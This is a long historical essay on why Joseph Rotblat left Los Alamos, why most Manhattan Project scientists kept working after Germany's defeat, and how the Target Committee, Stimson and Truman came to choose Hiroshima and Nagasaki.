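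Rotblat accepted the job, and for several years after the war he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would go on to work for the British atomic programme. So when he left the American bomb project in 1944, he did not give up nuclear physics or cut his ties with the people who would build a British bomb. He resolved to change fields only after Hiroshima, and in 1950 he took up a post in medical physics at a London hospital. Brown calls his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat published, "but no less noble". That seems fair, since Rotblat could have had several reasons for leaving and still have been sincere about the one he gave.

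### Was he the only one?

Sources differ on what made Rotblat's departure unique. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, called him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. British Pugwash's *The Life and Work of Prof Joseph Rotblat* calls him the only wartime scientist to leave for moral reasons, without the condition about Germany. Underwood's article calls him the only scientist to leave at all.

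The last version is wrong. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks at Los Alamos, mainly because he could not stand the security rules. He was objecting to how the army ran the project, not to the bomb.

Other physicists had moral objections and never joined. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names Max Born, a leading German-born theorist, and Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission. Franco Rasetti, an old colleague of Fermi's from Rome, also refused. They refused even when Germany might have been building a bomb, so learning that it wasn't could not have changed their minds. Rotblat had accepted the argument from deterrence, and he left when it no longer applied.

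Holdren's version is the most defensible because it is the narrowest. No second case seems to have come to light, but the evidence can't rule one out. Rotblat's official reason for leaving was personal, and hardly anyone knew the real one until 1985. If another scientist had left for the same reason, accepted the same terms and never written about it, he would appear to have left because of family troubles. Holdren was on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published Rotblat's article, and had pressed Rotblat to write it, so he wasn't a detached observer either.

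### Why his departure changed nothing

Security officers threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, according to The New York Review's obituary. He kept quiet and said goodbye to Oppenheimer without discussing his reasons. His friends gave him a party, and most of them thought he was going to Europe because he was unhappy and wanted to find his wife.

Rotblat could not explain his decision without mentioning the intelligence about Germany, so the ban kept both hidden. Colleagues who had joined for the same reason did not learn that he thought the danger was over. A public resignation might at least have made them discuss it, but the reasons they later gave him for staying, above all scientific curiosity, suggest that few would have followed him.

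The laboratory could also manage without him. He had been measuring the gamma rays from fission. The work was useful, but the bomb did not depend on it, and thousands of people remained.

Rotblat did not talk publicly about his departure for decades after the ban on discussing it had stopped mattering. Sherwin, who had written a book about the project, told him with some embarrassment that he had missed the story. Rotblat replied that the fault was his own, because he had not wanted to discuss it.

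By then he had rejected the argument that brought him into the project, that a British or American bomb would deter Hitler. He had come to believe that Hitler would have used a bomb of his own whatever the consequences. Although he did not regret leaving, he wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would not join such a project again in a similar situation, because moral ideas seem to go "overboard once military action starts".

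## Why did the other scientists at Los Alamos stay?

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have stayed because they were absorbed in a very hard problem and did not stop to ask whether they still needed to solve it. Some wanted to shorten the war with Japan, and a few persuaded themselves that the world had to see an atomic bomb before it could make a lasting peace. Nearly all of them gave these reasons years later, when they knew what the bombs had done.

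Many of them also had very little time to reconsider. Scientists who believed that Germany was the target, as Bethe and Seaborg did, had no obvious reason to do so until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, less than ten weeks before the Trinity test. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the bomb than between the German surrender and its use. He was defending his loyalty, so he had reason to stress how hard he had worked, but the laboratory's schedule supports his account.

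### The implosion crisis

Until the summer of 1944 the laboratory hoped to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, and its chemists were trying to make the metal extremely pure. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of certain light elements, so a trace of these elements could start the reaction too early. The chemists were aiming for about three neutrons a minute from each gram, according to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). One team did nothing but look for contamination, including dust from the air and scuffings from the floor.

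Then the physicists discovered that reactor-made plutonium contained a second kind, plutonium-240, which splits by itself and releases neutrons. Purifying the metal further would not help, because the chemists could not separate one kind of plutonium from the other.

That left implosion as the only way to use Hanford's plutonium. If implosion failed too, the whole project would depend on uranium and the less efficient gun method, according to Atomic Archive. In July 1944 Oppenheimer began to reorganise the laboratory. Robert Bacher led the new G Division, named after "gadget", the code word for the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky led another division for the explosives. The chemists and physicists working on the plutonium gun moved to implosion, and recruiters went to Chicago and Oak Ridge for more people.

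Bacher's groups had to find out what happened inside a ball of metal while explosives crushed it in a tiny fraction of a second. *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, describes five methods they developed side by side. One group put a powerful radioactive source inside the sphere and recorded the radiation that passed through the metal during the implosion. For the first shots, in October 1944, they sat in sealed army tanks because they did not know how badly the explosion would contaminate the canyon. Another group set pins about a millimetre apart and timed the moving metal as it touched each one. A third spent months on a grid of tiny X-ray counters and gave up in March 1945.

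The laboratory had deadlines both before and after Germany's surrender. In April its leaders froze the design of the implosion bomb and dropped the alternatives because time was short. The group working on the initiator, which supplies the neutrons that start the chain reaction, had until 1 May to decide whether one was feasible. The group decided it was, and the chemists finished the first usable initiator in early June.

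Robert Wilson, then 31, led the Research Division, which had about 40 physicists. In March 1945 Oppenheimer asked them to measure the nuclear effects of the test explosion, which was three or four months away. In *A Reluctant Division Leader*, Wilson remembers that they "pitched in with gusto" and that everyone was "hysterically busy". He and a colleague drove some 200 miles on a whim to watch a rehearsal with 100 tons of TNT, and helped stack the boxes. It took place on 7 May, the day German commanders signed the surrender at Reims. Wilson describes the explosion and the electrical signals it produced, but does not mention the surrender.

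Byers points out that the Met Lab in Chicago had largely solved its main problems by 1944, and that its slower pace gave scientists time to discuss the bomb's future and, later, to protest against its use. This suggests that the workload at Los Alamos helped keep people from asking questions, although Szilard, who was in Chicago, would probably have asked them anywhere.

### Scientific curiosity

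In his 1985 article, Rotblat listed the reasons colleagues had given him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Scientists who gave this reason thought they should wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb.

Byers writes that physicists had little doubt in 1944 that the bombs would work, which would have left them less to be curious about. They may have been that sure of the gun-type bomb, but they were unsure enough about implosion to insist on a test.

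The work also interested them for its own sake. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born theorist at the laboratory, recalled in *The Los Alamos years* (1967) that physicists feared "the powers of evil" would get the weapon first, but "were also attracted by the unique challenge" of taming "an essentially cosmic process". He was explaining why physicists took up the work, not why they continued after Germany's defeat, but the challenge remained after the fear had gone.

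In January 1945, for example, a group under Frisch dropped a slug of uranium compound through a nearly critical stack of the same material, an experiment they called "tickling the dragon's tail". For an instant, the stack ran the kind of fast chain reaction that drives a bomb, producing up to 20 million watts. This gave the group direct evidence of an explosive chain reaction six months before Trinity. Someone who had just done this would understandably want to see the project completed.

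Wilson's reasons for accepting his job were similar. At first he shouted at Oppenheimer that he would not run a division, because he had come to do physics. He wrote that "everyone has his price," and he accepted when Fermi offered to meet him for a few moments every week to talk about the division's experiments.

Oppenheimer thought most of the scientists were motivated by more than curiosity. In October 1944 Parsons, the navy officer in charge of ordnance, seems to have doubted whether they would see the work through to a usable weapon. Oppenheimer told Groves that only a few of them were interested purely in the science. He thought most saw the work as a mission that would fail if it ended in the laboratory. He was reassuring his boss, so he may have exaggerated, but he was describing people he worked with every day. If he was right, many of them wanted to deliver a weapon and would not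 have been satisfied with a successful test alone.

### "I simply didn't think"

Richard Feynman, who later won a Nobel Prize, gave the best-known explanation. In BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that he began the work because of the German danger, and that once people decide to do a project like that, they keep trying to make it succeed. He thought he had acted wrongly, "immorally I would say", in forgetting why he had begun. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him that he had to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said.

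Feynman had joined the project before finishing his doctorate. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he says that while people higher up worried about big decisions, "I worried about no big decisions." His wife was seriously ill in the spring of 1945, and she died in June. A young man in his position may well have left the purpose of the bomb to others.

But Bethe, who ran the Theoretical Division, remembered much the same thing. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes his testimony at the 1954 hearing that he and his colleagues started thinking about the bomb's moral implications only when it was dropped on Japan. Bethe was speaking nine years after the war and Feynman 36 years after it. Their accounts are more believable because neither flatters the speaker, but no document could show what Feynman failed to think about in May 1945.

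### The war with Japan

Another group on Rotblat's list accepted that a bomb could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They planned to address its future use once there was peace.

The argument that the bomb would shorten the war predates Hiroshima. In his April 1945 memorandum, Groves told Stimson that the bomb should help to win the war sooner "with a saving in American lives and treasure". Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised Oppenheimer but kept his main job in radar, also accepted the bombings as a way to end the war quickly. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, an essay on Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, adds that he knew Japan was already defeated.

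The argument that the bomb would save lives in the Pacific probably mattered more after Germany surrendered in May 1945 than before. It is unlikely to have kept people at work through the winter if they still thought the bomb was meant for Germany.

Others may have seen themselves as serving until the war was over. Philip Morrison, who arrived in August 1944 and later helped design the core of the implosion bomb, was a civilian, but in the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999) he describes himself as "enlisted for the duration". Someone who felt that way would not have expected to go home when Germany had surrendered but Japan had not.

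### Careers

Rotblat also knew scientists who agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid that saying so would hurt their careers. He did not name them, and Feynman, Bethe, Weisskopf and Wilson did not say they stayed for this reason. Their not mentioning it is weak evidence against career fears as a motive, because people seldom admit to them.

The fear would have been reasonable, because many people at the laboratory were in their twenties and some of the most influential physicists in the country were running it. Anyone who left would also have had to explain their departure to future employers without revealing what the work had been.

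Some of the staff had university posts to go back to. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the laboratory drew up its first contract for academics on leave in September 1944. It ran for six months, with cover until the next academic year if the project ended. A scientist with this contract could probably have gone home in the spring of 1945 without making a public stand. But the soldiers on the technical staff could not resign, and young civilians who left risked being drafted.

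### Leaving the decision to others

Rotblat thought that the scientists with a social conscience were a minority. He wrote that most had no moral scruples and "were quite content to leave it to others" to decide how to use their work.

This is a harsh judgement from someone who left in December 1944 and so did not see how his colleagues behaved when Germany surrendered. Once he had asked to leave, security rules stopped him from discussing the question with them. His list comes from earlier conversations and much later ones.

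His claim is hard to test, because people who were untroubled had little reason to write about it. The memoir of Robert Serber, a theorist at Los Alamos, does not try to justify his work on moral grounds. Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies* recounts that his collaborator, Robert Crease, outlined a passage that would have done so, and that Serber rejected it. Serber may have thought there was nothing to justify, or that his conscience was a private matter. The scientists who explained themselves at length, such as Wilson, often had regrets, so published recollections probably overstate how troubled the laboratory's scientists were.

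### The "Impact of the Gadget" meeting

At least one group asked why they were continuing. Wilson had been a pacifist before the war. When Los Alamos was being set up, he asked Oppenheimer why the Russians were not involved, and Oppenheimer changed the subject. At the laboratory, Wilson listened to Bohr, whom he later called almost the conscience of the project.

In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1982), Wilson describes calling a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget". He and his cyclotron group had come from Princeton, where they had sat through many solemn talks about the impact of one thing on another. After he put up notices for the meeting, Oppenheimer called him in and warned that he would get into trouble with army security. Wilson said it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

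About 20 people, including Weisskopf, met in the cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was won or nearly won. Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion.

He pointed out that governments were about to meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If they did not know about the bomb, they would be planning the peace without considering the weapon most likely to destroy it. The scientists already distrusted the army's security officers and feared that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They also believed that if they could build a bomb, anyone could. They left agreeing that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

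Wilson placed the meeting between January and April 1945. If he was right about Oppenheimer's argument, it took place between 12 February, when the Allies announced the San Francisco conference at the end of the Yalta meeting, and 25 April, when the conference opened. The building was cold, which suggests the meeting took place early in that period.

Accounts of the meeting differ. Wilson described one meeting in 1982, but the Truthout essay refers to several formal discussions, including one called "The impact of the gadget on civilization", and says Oppenheimer attended most of them. The essay also gives a different version of Oppenheimer's argument, that the bomb had to be used publicly so that people would understand the danger and look for ways to control it. Wilson wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place and often argued with Oppenheimer about this. The meeting may have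 ended in agreement partly because "demonstrate" could mean either exploding the bomb in a desert or destroying a city with it.

Wilson also contradicted himself. In 1970, on the 25th anniversary of Trinity, he wrote that he had often wondered why Germany's defeat did not make him re-examine his part in the work. "The thought never occurred to me," he wrote, and as far as he knew none of his friends had raised it either. But in 1982 he described a meeting on almost exactly that question.

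Both accounts could be true. Wilson's 1970 account was about the German surrender, and the meeting took place some weeks before it. A group that had already argued the matter through with Oppenheimer might have felt no need to do so again in May. But Wilson may also have come to remember the meeting as more directly about stopping than it was. The 1970 account is probably the better guide to how he felt in May, because it is earlier and less flattering to him. In another recollection quoted in the Truthout essay, he said he would have liked to stop and could not understand why he hadn't, but that stopping "was not in the air".

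Oppenheimer's argument also had a practical problem, because nobody could have demonstrated a bomb before the San Francisco conference opened. Makhijani (2025) notes that Los Alamos did not receive its first plutonium from Hanford until February, and in April Groves expected the first bomb in August. Wilson should have known that no bomb would be ready in time, because he sat on a board that heard when the uranium and plutonium would arrive. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before Trinity, without knowing about the bomb.

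The scientists could still have argued that the new organisation needed to know about the bomb early on. That would have justified revealing it at some point, but not rushing to finish it by the summer or dropping it on a city. Nobody seems to have called another meeting when the June date passed. Wilson himself called the group's conclusion a "rationalization". He also said he always felt about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence, which may explain why the argument persuaded him.

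### What the scientists did not know

The scientists at Los Alamos knew much more about the bomb than about the plans for it. Oppenheimer had resisted compartmentalisation inside the laboratory, so they could discuss technical problems fairly freely. But according to Makhijani, Bush decided not to tell them about policy. The Truthout essay claims that they still came to understand what the Alsos mission had found, but Wilson remembered understanding it only at the end of the war in Europe.

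In his 1995 article, Makhijani asked how many scientists would have left if they had known in 1943 that Japan might be the first target, and whether the others could still have finished a bomb in time. He thought nobody could answer these questions, but some evidence bears on them.

If the scientists had learned in 1943 that the committee had discussed using the first bomb on Japanese warships in a Pacific harbour, probably few would have resigned. They were afraid of a German bomb, and an American bomb could deter Germany even if the first one was meant for Japan. That summer Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist on the project, was frightened enough to urge Groves to warn the American public of a possible atomic attack.

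By May 1945 the scientists could work out the target for themselves, since Japan was the only major enemy still fighting. Makhijani found that none of them quit when Germany was defeated. By then they had worked on the bomb for two years and were about to find out whether it worked.

The news from Strasbourg might have made more difference. Rotblat left because of what he had heard about Germany, not because he knew about Japan. If Oppenheimer had announced in December that there was no German bomb, the whole laboratory would have had a reason to discuss whether to continue, five months before Germany surrendered. A few more people might have left, but most would probably have stayed, because the people at Wilson's meeting already thought the war in Europe was nearly over and still agreed to finish the bomb.

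A few resignations could have delayed the implosion bomb, which depended on small groups of specialists. They would have affected the gun-type bomb much less, because its field tests had gone well in late 1944 and it mainly needed uranium from Oak Ridge.

### What the wartime records show

The laboratory's records contain little about why people stayed. Hawkins wrote in the August 1946 preface to his history that an official record had to leave out many "subjective factors". He praised the staff's "unity of purpose" but did not discuss whether the purpose had changed.

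The records show that the laboratory was preparing to make more bombs. In July 1945 it set up a new division for engineering and production, because its leaders expected to be manufacturing bombs for a long time. The war ended before the division was properly organised.

Groves did not think his scientists were having second thoughts. On 27 March 1945, around the time of Wilson's meeting, Patterson asked him whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. According to his note of the conversation, which Byers quotes, Groves replied that he had heard no rumours of it, and that backing out would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. He and Patterson agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead".

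## How did Japanese cities become the target?

The choice of cities began with the design of the bomb. In early 1944 Los Alamos gave up on a bomb for sinking ships and concentrated on one that would destroy as many ordinary buildings as possible. In April and May 1945 a committee of officers and scientists picked the cities. None of these people had to ask whether the United States should use the bomb. When more senior officials finally reviewed the list, they removed Kyoto but kept most of the plan.

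Germany was defeated and Japan posed no nuclear threat, so the project's purpose was now to end a war the United States was already winning.

### The war with Japan in spring 1945

The historian Sean Malloy (2009) writes in *Four Days in May* that the Japanese navy had virtually ceased to exist after the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. American submarines were cutting off the home islands, and American bombers were burning the cities. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed as many as 100,000 people. But Japan was still fighting hard, and the battle for Okinawa lasted from April until 23 June.

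American commanders disagreed about what to do after Okinawa. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, recounts that Admiral Ernest King wanted to seize islands off the Chinese coast and tighten the blockade. General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific commanders, preferred to attack Japan directly, according to extracts from Groves's memoirs in Isegoria. On 25 May the Joint Chiefs ordered an invasion of Kyushu for 1 November, a month later than they had planned in 1944. The final assault on Japan would need an estimated 36 divisions, about 1.5 million men.

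Truman reviewed the Kyushu plan with the Joint Chiefs on 18 June and heard a range of casualty estimates. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that defenders of the bombings spoke after the war of up to a million dead, wounded or missing, and that historians still dispute how inflated such figures were.

The invasion plan did not depend on the bomb. Groves told Stimson and Marshall that it would be a serious mistake to delay any feasible operation in the hope that a bomb would replace it. The Joint Chiefs never formally considered the bomb, partly because of secrecy and partly because Admiral Leahy did not expect much from it. The men planning to use it hoped the shock would make Japan surrender sooner, but they could not count on this, and Marshall thought the first bomb might not be enough.

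Some officials wanted to try diplomacy as well. The United States was demanding unconditional surrender, and on 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged Truman to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Stimson agreed with the idea, but at a meeting the next day he said the time was wrong, and Marshall backed him. Stimson explained in his diary that the bomb would "govern the whole situation" and that he could not mention it in front of some of the people there.

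William Castle, a former State Department official, later wondered whether Stimson and Marshall had wanted the war to last long enough to try the bomb. Malloy rejects this because Stimson was far from eager to use the bomb, and argues instead that Stimson expected to return to the question of surrender terms once it was nearly ready. Malloy's explanation seems more likely, but postponing the question still meant that officials decided how to use the bomb before they decided what surrender they would accept.

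### From ships to cities

In 1943 the Military Policy Committee leaned towards dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk. Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, traces how Los Alamos moved away from that idea. Late that year Oppenheimer, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that the blast from a bomb exploding in the air would barely damage ships, although its radiation would be deadly up to two-thirds of a mile away. An underwater explosion might damage ships two miles away in deep water, but perhaps only 300 yards in a shallow harbour.

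By November 1943 the Ordnance Division under Parsons was designing five weapons, some for use in the air and some underwater. It was also considering a bomb that would fit in the space of a torpedo. Oppenheimer thought this was too many designs and asked Parsons to postpone the underwater work. Parsons objected at first but agreed in early 1944. A bomb that exploded in the air was easier to design, and their superiors wanted a working weapon quickly.

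In May 1944 Parsons told Groves that he planned to set the height of the explosion to damage as many "dwellings and factories" as possible beyond repair. A blast at that height flattens light buildings, which filled Japanese cities, but does much less damage to bunkers or warships.

The difficulty of aiming was another reason to prefer a city. The plane had to drop the bomb from about 30,000 feet to escape the explosion, and bombers often missed small targets from that height. When ordinary bombs missed, the air force could send more planes, but it would have very few atomic bombs. An atomic bomb that missed its aiming point in a large city would still destroy much of the city.

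Malloy does not think anyone at Los Alamos set out to choose the target. Groves knew about the design changes, and Conant heard estimates of the damage when he visited in the summer of 1944, but nobody in Washington took up the choice of target. Some people at the laboratory suggested a demonstration in an empty place. Parsons dismissed them as "tender souls" and warned that observers would find an explosion in the desert disappointing, and Oppenheimer agreed. By December, Parsons was asking only which city to destroy first.

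Malloy points out that Los Alamos had already been working for months on a bomb for use against cities when the Americans turned to deliberate attacks on whole urban areas in late 1944 and early 1945. This is good evidence against the view, held by many historians, that the firebombing led to the atomic attacks on cities by accustoming American leaders to killing civilians. Malloy accepts that the fire raids made the plan easier to approve later.

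But the bomb's design explains less than Malloy implies. It ruled out warships as targets, but an explosion in the air could still have wrecked an arsenal or an army depot. Styer had suggested Tokyo in May 1943, so the idea of bombing a city did not start at Los Alamos. The recorded objection to his suggestion had nothing to do with civilians.

### The Target Committee

The Target Committee brought together officers and scientists from the air force and the Manhattan Project. The air force members included Tibbets and Brigadier General Lauris Norstad, chief of staff of the Twentieth Air Force, which was bombing Japan. The project's members included the British physicist William Penney, von Neumann, and Parsons's deputy Norman Ramsey. Groves and his deputy, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, co-chaired the committee, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*.

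At its first meeting, on 27 April, the committee decided to look for large urban areas at least three miles across. Sixteen areas were put forward for study, according to the museum's introduction to its reprint of *Target Committee Recommendations* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945). Tokyo ranked low because it was already "practically all bombed and burned out". Hiroshima was the largest untouched target not on the bombers' priority list.

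The committee met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Derry and Ramsey's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) records that a scientist named Stearns presented five places. Each had to be an important target in a large urban area, vulnerable to blast and unlikely to be attacked before August. The committee recommended the first four in the table, in that order.

| Target | Grade | The committee's reasons | What happened later |
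|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people, new industries and an educated population | Stimson removed it |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port, with hills that might focus the blast | Bombed on 6 August |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft works, docks and oil refineries | Off the list by 28 May |
| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arms works | First choice on 9 August, but the crew could not see it |
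| Niigata | B | A growing port with machine-tool works and oil refineries | On the final list, but planners in the Pacific rejected it |

The third condition meant that the air force had to avoid bombing these targets, and it was willing to reserve all five unless something unforeseen happened. Otherwise there might have been little left to bomb, since the Twentieth Air Force planned to destroy every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946. Groves wanted undamaged targets because a bomb dropped on ruins would have had few buildings to knock down, and nobody could have told how much of the damage was new. Hiroshima might have escaped the fire raids for a while anyway, because its rivers made it a poor target for incendiary bombs.

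The committee also wanted the bomb to have the greatest possible psychological effect on Japan, and its first use to be spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. Members thought the people of Kyoto were "more highly intelligent" and so better able to appreciate what had hit them. Malloy points out that nobody seems to have asked how terror among Kyoto's citizens would make the government in Tokyo surrender. The committee considered the emperor's palace too, which was the most famous target but had the least strategic value, and left any decision on it to higher authorities.

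They agreed that if the first bomb was aimed at a small military target, that target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage. At the last meeting, on 28 May, they had three cities, Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, whose main war plants were small and scattered around the edges. They decided not to aim at the plants and to try to put the first bomb in the centre of the chosen city.

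McGeorge Bundy put together Stimson's 1947 defence of the bombings and later became President Kennedy's national security adviser. He eventually accepted that, although each city contained military objectives, "the true object of attack was the city itself" (quoted in Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction*, 2015).

### The dispute over Kyoto

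Stimson and Marshall discussed the bomb on 29 May without knowing what the Target Committee had recommended the day before. Stimson disliked the bombing of cities. On 16 May he had told Truman that the air force should keep to precision bombing in Japan, and that new weapons should also spare civilians as far as possible. Marshall now suggested using the first bombs on "straight military objectives such as a large naval installation". If that failed, he wanted to name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave before attacking one.

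The next morning Stimson sent for Groves and asked for the target list. Groves said he would rather show it to Marshall first. According to Groves, Stimson answered that "on this matter I am the kingpin" and told him to have the report brought over.

Stimson rejected Kyoto at once. He had visited the city in the 1920s and knew its importance to the Japanese as their ancient capital and a religious centre. He also thought that destroying it would harm America's standing after the war. Groves argued that a city of a million people must be doing a great deal of war work, and read out figures for its factory space. He also wanted Kyoto because the damage would stop inside the city, which would show exactly how powerful the bomb was.

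In a note written straight after the meeting, which Malloy quotes, Groves reported that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto", though in his memoirs he described an argument about Kyoto alone. Malloy takes the note as a sign that the two men objected to the whole approach, and given what Marshall had said the day before, Malloy may well be right. If so, they did not press the objection. On 13 June Groves showed Marshall a new list that still included Hiroshima and Niigata, with Kokura in place of Kyoto. Marshall preferred Kokura, probably because its arsenal was the closest thing on the list to a purely military target.

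Groves kept asking for Kyoto. On 21 July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference, Groves got Stimson's aide George Harrison to cable Stimson about making Kyoto, which the cable called Stimson's "pet city", the first choice. Stimson refused again and Truman supported him, so Groves gave up and Nagasaki went on the list. Groves later wrote that he was glad Stimson had overruled him, because the decision had greatly reduced Japanese casualties.

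### The Interim Committee

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee in early May, with Truman's approval, mainly to plan for atomic energy after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) lists its members as Stimson, Harrison, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and Byrnes, who represented Truman. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as a Scientific Panel. Groves later said that the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public and other countries that the War Department had not made the decisions alone.

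On the morning of 31 May the committee talked mostly about the post-war world, including what to tell the Soviet Union. Targets came up over lunch, when Lawrence suggested a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. *The Interim Committee Report*, part of an official history, gives the reasons for rejecting it. The bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a later attack would lose its shock value. Oppenheimer and Groves argued that the only way to demonstrate the bomb was to use it on real buildings.

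The discussion continued in the afternoon, after Marshall had left. The minutes record little about who argued for what. Stimson said they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant suggested a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed.

This sounded like a compromise between a factory and a city, but the Target Committee had already decided to ignore factories and aim for the city centre. Malloy found no evidence that Groves, who was in the room, told Stimson or Conant about that decision, then or later.

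On 1 June the committee met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, mainly to learn how quickly another country could build similar plants. It then formally recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. It reaffirmed the recommendation on 21 June, after the Scientific Panel rejected the Franck Report's case for a demonstration. Six days later Bard broke with the others and asked that Japan be warned first.

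The members argued about how to use the bomb, but hardly about whether to use it. Arthur Compton recalled that its use seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. They did not discuss what terms Japan might accept, and nobody at the meetings was an expert on Japan. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer said later. The recommendation therefore rested on the assumption that a big enough shock would end the war, which nobody there was in a good position to test.

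Stimson's reasons for agreeing are hard to determine. Malloy suggests that the bomb's design left him few options, that he saw Kyoto's removal from the target list as part of a compromise, and that he let himself believe a war plant among houses was mainly a military target. On 6 June he took the recommendation to Truman and complained again about the bombing of cities. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also told Truman he worried that the air force might leave no undamaged place in which to show the new weapon's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.

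### Where the bombs fell

The order of 25 July listed Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki as targets. It left the choice among them to commanders in the Pacific, who could also drop more bombs as soon as the bombs were ready. When General Carl Spaatz, the air commander, reported that every city on the list except Hiroshima seemed to have a camp for Allied prisoners, Groves sent word that the targets had not changed but that Spaatz could put Hiroshima first.

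The crews picked their own aiming points. At Hiroshima they chose a T-shaped bridge in the middle of the city because it was easy to see from the air. The bomb killed roughly 80,000 people at once and destroyed the centre, but left the big war plants on the outskirts largely untouched.

On 9 August smoke hid the arsenal at Kokura, so the plane went on to Nagasaki. The planned aiming point there was in a downtown residential district, but cloud covered most of the city. The bombardier found a gap and dropped the bomb several miles north of the aiming point, where it exploded between two war plants. By accident, this attack came closer than the one on Hiroshima to what the Interim Committee had recommended. About 35,000 people died immediately, fewer than half as many as at Hiroshima, although the bomb was more powerful.

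### Did anyone decide?

In the traditional account, Truman weighed invading Japan, with a terrible loss of life, against using the bomb, and chose the bomb. Stimson's 1947 article did the most to establish this version. Groves added in his memoirs that Truman must have done "some real soul-searching", but he also called the decision "one of noninterference", meaning that Truman chose not to upset the existing plans.

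The second description fits the records better. Truman never signed an order to use the bomb, and plans for the invasion and the atomic attacks were going ahead at the same time. Burr quotes Norris's similar view that Truman decided "not to override previous plans", and notes that Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real decision, because he chose between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

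They have a point, since Truman could have changed the surrender terms or waited, and in July he refused to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. But choosing how to end the war is different from asking whether to drop the bomb, and Malloy finds no evidence that any high-level American official ever considered the second question. That is slightly too strong. Roosevelt asked Bush in September 1944 whether to use the bomb on Japan or only threaten to, and Patterson asked Groves whether Germany's defeat changed anything, but neither question led to a proper review.

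Truman may have heard a serious case against using the bomb at the meeting of 18 June, but the evidence is too uncertain to show that he did. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later recalled proposing that the United States offer to let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb before using it. But the minutes mention only "certain other matters", and in another account McCloy asked why they should not use the bomb.

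In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. That decision was to spare Kyoto, according to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*. On Wellerstein's reading, Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Truman believed he had chosen a military target over a civilian one. Truman therefore probably believed his public statement that Hiroshima was "a military base".

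The main evidence is Truman's diary for 25 July. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and not at women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". The public statement alone would prove little, because officials were then working hard to present the targets as military, but Truman had less reason to mislead anyone in his diary. The target descriptions at Potsdam also emphasised factories and bases, and there is no sign that anyone told Truman the crews would aim for the greatest damage to the city.

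The meeting of 6 June is harder to explain, because Stimson brought Truman a recommendation that involved workers' homes and talked about needing an undamaged place to show the bomb's strength. Truman may not have taken in what that meant, or he may have forgotten it by late July, but he had enough information to work out that many civilians would die. Eighteen years before Wellerstein's book, Malloy read the same diary entry as self-deception, made easier by misleading descriptions of the targets. The two explanations are similar, and the diary cannot show whether Truman failed to understand or preferred not to.

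Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's argument. Ross calls it the most original and provocative part of the book and finds the treatment of the bombings rigorous, though he thinks the chapters on 1945 to 1950 are less even. Lauder, a former CIA official, writes in the review *The Burden of the Bomb* that Wellerstein makes a strong case about Kyoto. Lauder compares Truman's assent to the target list with the political scientist Warner Schilling's idea of deciding "without actually choosing", and is surprised that the book does not cite Schilling.

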